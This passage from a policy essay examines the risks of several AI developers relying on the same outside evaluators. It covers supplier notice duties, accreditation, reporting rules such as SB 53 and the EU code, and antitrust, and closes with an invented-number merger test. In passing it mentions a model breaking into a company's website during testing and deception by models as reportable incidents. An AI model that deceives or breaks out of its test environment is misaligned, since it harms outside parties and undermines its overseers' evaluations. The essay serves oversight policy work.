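A supplier that learns of a fault from one customer should warn every customer that might be affected. Irregular's customers learned of the open internet connection at different times, and a contract could require the supplier to notify them all together. The supplier could stage its notices, as DORA does with reports, to warn customers before anyone knows the full cause. It might first say only that some test networks could reach the internet and that customers should stop using them, then send the details after investigating. Neither notice would need to name the customer that found the fault or describe that customer's model.

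Early notice carries some risk. If the fault is a security hole, every additional person who knows about it before the repair could leak it. The supplier could first tell each customer how to protect itself and leave out the instructions an attacker would need.

Keeping each developer's work in separate systems limits leaks more directly. But customers need a way to check that the supplier has done this, and an inspection by one developer could expose a competitor's model. DORA addresses the same problem among banks by letting a supplier offer another form of assurance when an inspection would affect other clients' rights. Customers can also appoint an outside auditor or share a pool of auditors. An auditor could confirm the separation to all four developers without showing any of them another's work.

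Separation would not have prevented the fault at Irregular, because the same mistake can exist in four separate test networks. Someone who did not build the networks would have to check them to catch such a fault.

A transition period helps only if the customer has another supplier to move to. For hosting, the notice period should be at least as long as the move would take. If adapting a model's software to another host's chips takes five months, 90 days' notice leaves a gap of about two months. For evaluation, a developer could pay a second organisation a yearly fee to keep enough staff available for one urgent round of tests. The second organisation would not need a copy of the model until those tests, so this adds less risk of a leak than having both organisations test regularly.

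### Accredited evaluators

DORA specifies who may carry out test attacks on a bank's systems. Testers need proven expertise and either certification or adherence to a recognised code of conduct. They also need an independent report on how they control the risks of the test, and insurance against their own negligence. A bank that uses its own staff as testers must get approval and buy its information about likely attackers from an outside provider.

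Similar rules for AI evaluators would have required someone to examine Irregular's controls before it tested models with their safeguards switched off. They could also make it easier to hire a second evaluator, since a developer would not have to vet every candidate from the beginning.

Accreditation could make evaluators more alike if it required them all to run the same tests. It would be better for accreditation to set standards for security and competence and let evaluators design their own tests. In July 2026 the US administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). If such a body did all the testing itself, it would become another evaluator that every developer shared.

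### Current AI rules on evaluation and incidents

AI law contains some duties on outside evaluation and incident reporting, but the main rules apply to developers rather than their suppliers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, binds the largest developers.

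| Rule | Outside evaluation | Time limit for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expected for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Developers must disclose how far they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| DORA, for comparison | Attack tests at selected financial firms | 24 hours for the first notice |

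The EU code lets a developer go without an outside evaluation if it has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. This exception becomes easier to use as the number of evaluators falls, so a merger between two of them could weaken the requirement even if the code stays the same.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 covers thefts of models and losses of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model. If a model broke into a company's website during a test and injured nobody, the incident would probably not qualify. It could fall under the EU code, which sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither rule requires an evaluator to warn its other customers.

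Regulators could more easily notice when failures share a cause if they compared reports. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If two developers reported similar failures to different states, officials could check whether both developers had used the same supplier.

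Enforcement is strongest in the EU. *EU begins enforcing AI Act expanding oversight of OpenAI Anthropic and Google* reports that regulators can ask for access to models and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes a pact, announced by the White House on 29 September, under which the companies police themselves.

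Congress is considering stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. In a case like Irregular's, that liability could give developers a strong reason to do their own checks of an evaluator's networks.

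### Competition law

Four developers that separately choose the same evaluator because it is the best have not agreed on anything, but they may have a legal problem if they jointly decide to use only that evaluator. A rejected evaluator could accuse them of a boycott, and the chosen one could accuse them of colluding to force down its fees. US and EU law allow some joint purchasing, but require competitors to be careful about what they agree to and what information they exchange.

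On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Dario a raison »* that OpenAI and almost the whole American AI industry had joined the call. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

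The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not suppliers. But LeMagIT's *Peur de l'IA* (2026) interprets Amodei's proposal mainly as a way to build independent evaluation into developers' work, which would raise the question of who chooses the evaluators. If developers chose them jointly, plaintiffs could prove that more easily than an agreement they have to infer from speeches.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked competition experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what developers may do.

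That guidance might be enough for many of the safeguards described here. An evaluator can warn all its customers without any of them talking to each other, and an independent body can publish security standards that any evaluator may meet, leaving each developer to make its own choice. An exemption would matter more if developers wanted to assign evaluators among themselves, for example so that no evaluator tested all four companies' models. This could reduce the risk of a joint failure, but it would divide up the market.

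### Testing a proposed merger

The following test uses invented numbers to combine these safeguards with the earlier arithmetic. The test is an inference, and no regulator uses it as a procedure.

Two evaluators, Alder and Birch, want to merge. Developers W and X use only Alder, Y uses only Birch, and Z uses both. All four are about to release models with the same dangerous ability. Each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25, so there is an 8% chance that both miss it. The merged company would have better staff and a 15% chance of missing it. Each evaluator also has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes every model it holds, and the merged company would have the same chance.

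| | Alder and Birch | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous models passed as safe | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Chance that all four pass | 8% | 15% |
| Expected number of models stolen per year | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Chance that thieves take all four in a year | 0.01% | 1% |

1. **Find out what the merger would remove.** Alder and Birch do not owe each other anything that could cancel out, so this is not compression. Developer Z would lose a second opinion, and the other three would lose an organisation they could switch to.

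2. **Consider each kind of failure separately.** The merger lowers the expected number of missed dangers and thefts. It also makes it almost twice as likely that all four models pass as safe, and 100 times as likely that thieves take all four.

3. **Decide how much worse a joint failure would be.** Count each dangerous model that passes as 1 unit of harm, except that all four together do C. The expected harm from missed dangers is 0.36 + 0.08 × C before the merger and 0.15 × C afterwards. The merger is therefore worse if C is more than about 5.1. Four separate failures would do 4 units of harm, so the merger loses its advantage if failing together makes things about 30% worse.

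4. **Check whether a warning would reach everyone.** If Birch finds the danger in Y's model and the other developers hear about it in time, they can look for it in theirs. The danger then gets through only if both evaluators miss it, and the expected number of dangerous models passed falls from 0.68 to 0.32. That is well below the merged company's 0.60, even if a joint failure does no extra harm.

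5. **Look for the same improvement without a merger.** Perhaps Alder and Birch could each reduce their misses to 15% by training staff together while keeping their own tests. If the correlation stayed at 0.25, both would miss the danger only about 5% of the time. Joint training might raise the correlation, but it would have to go all the way to 1 before two evaluators did as badly as one.

6. **Write conditions for the failures that remain.** If the merger went ahead, the company could keep two teams with separate systems and different tests. Its contracts could require simultaneous notice to customers, a transition period and insurance for a loss that affects all four. An outside auditor would have to confirm the separation, because otherwise the company could save money by quietly combining the teams.

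7. **Ask what will happen if the merger does not.** On these numbers, a regulator should refuse it as long as Birch can survive alone. If Birch is about to close, the alternative to the merged company is Alder by itself, which would miss the danger in all four models 20% of the time. The merger would then be the better choice, unless another buyer would keep Birch independent.
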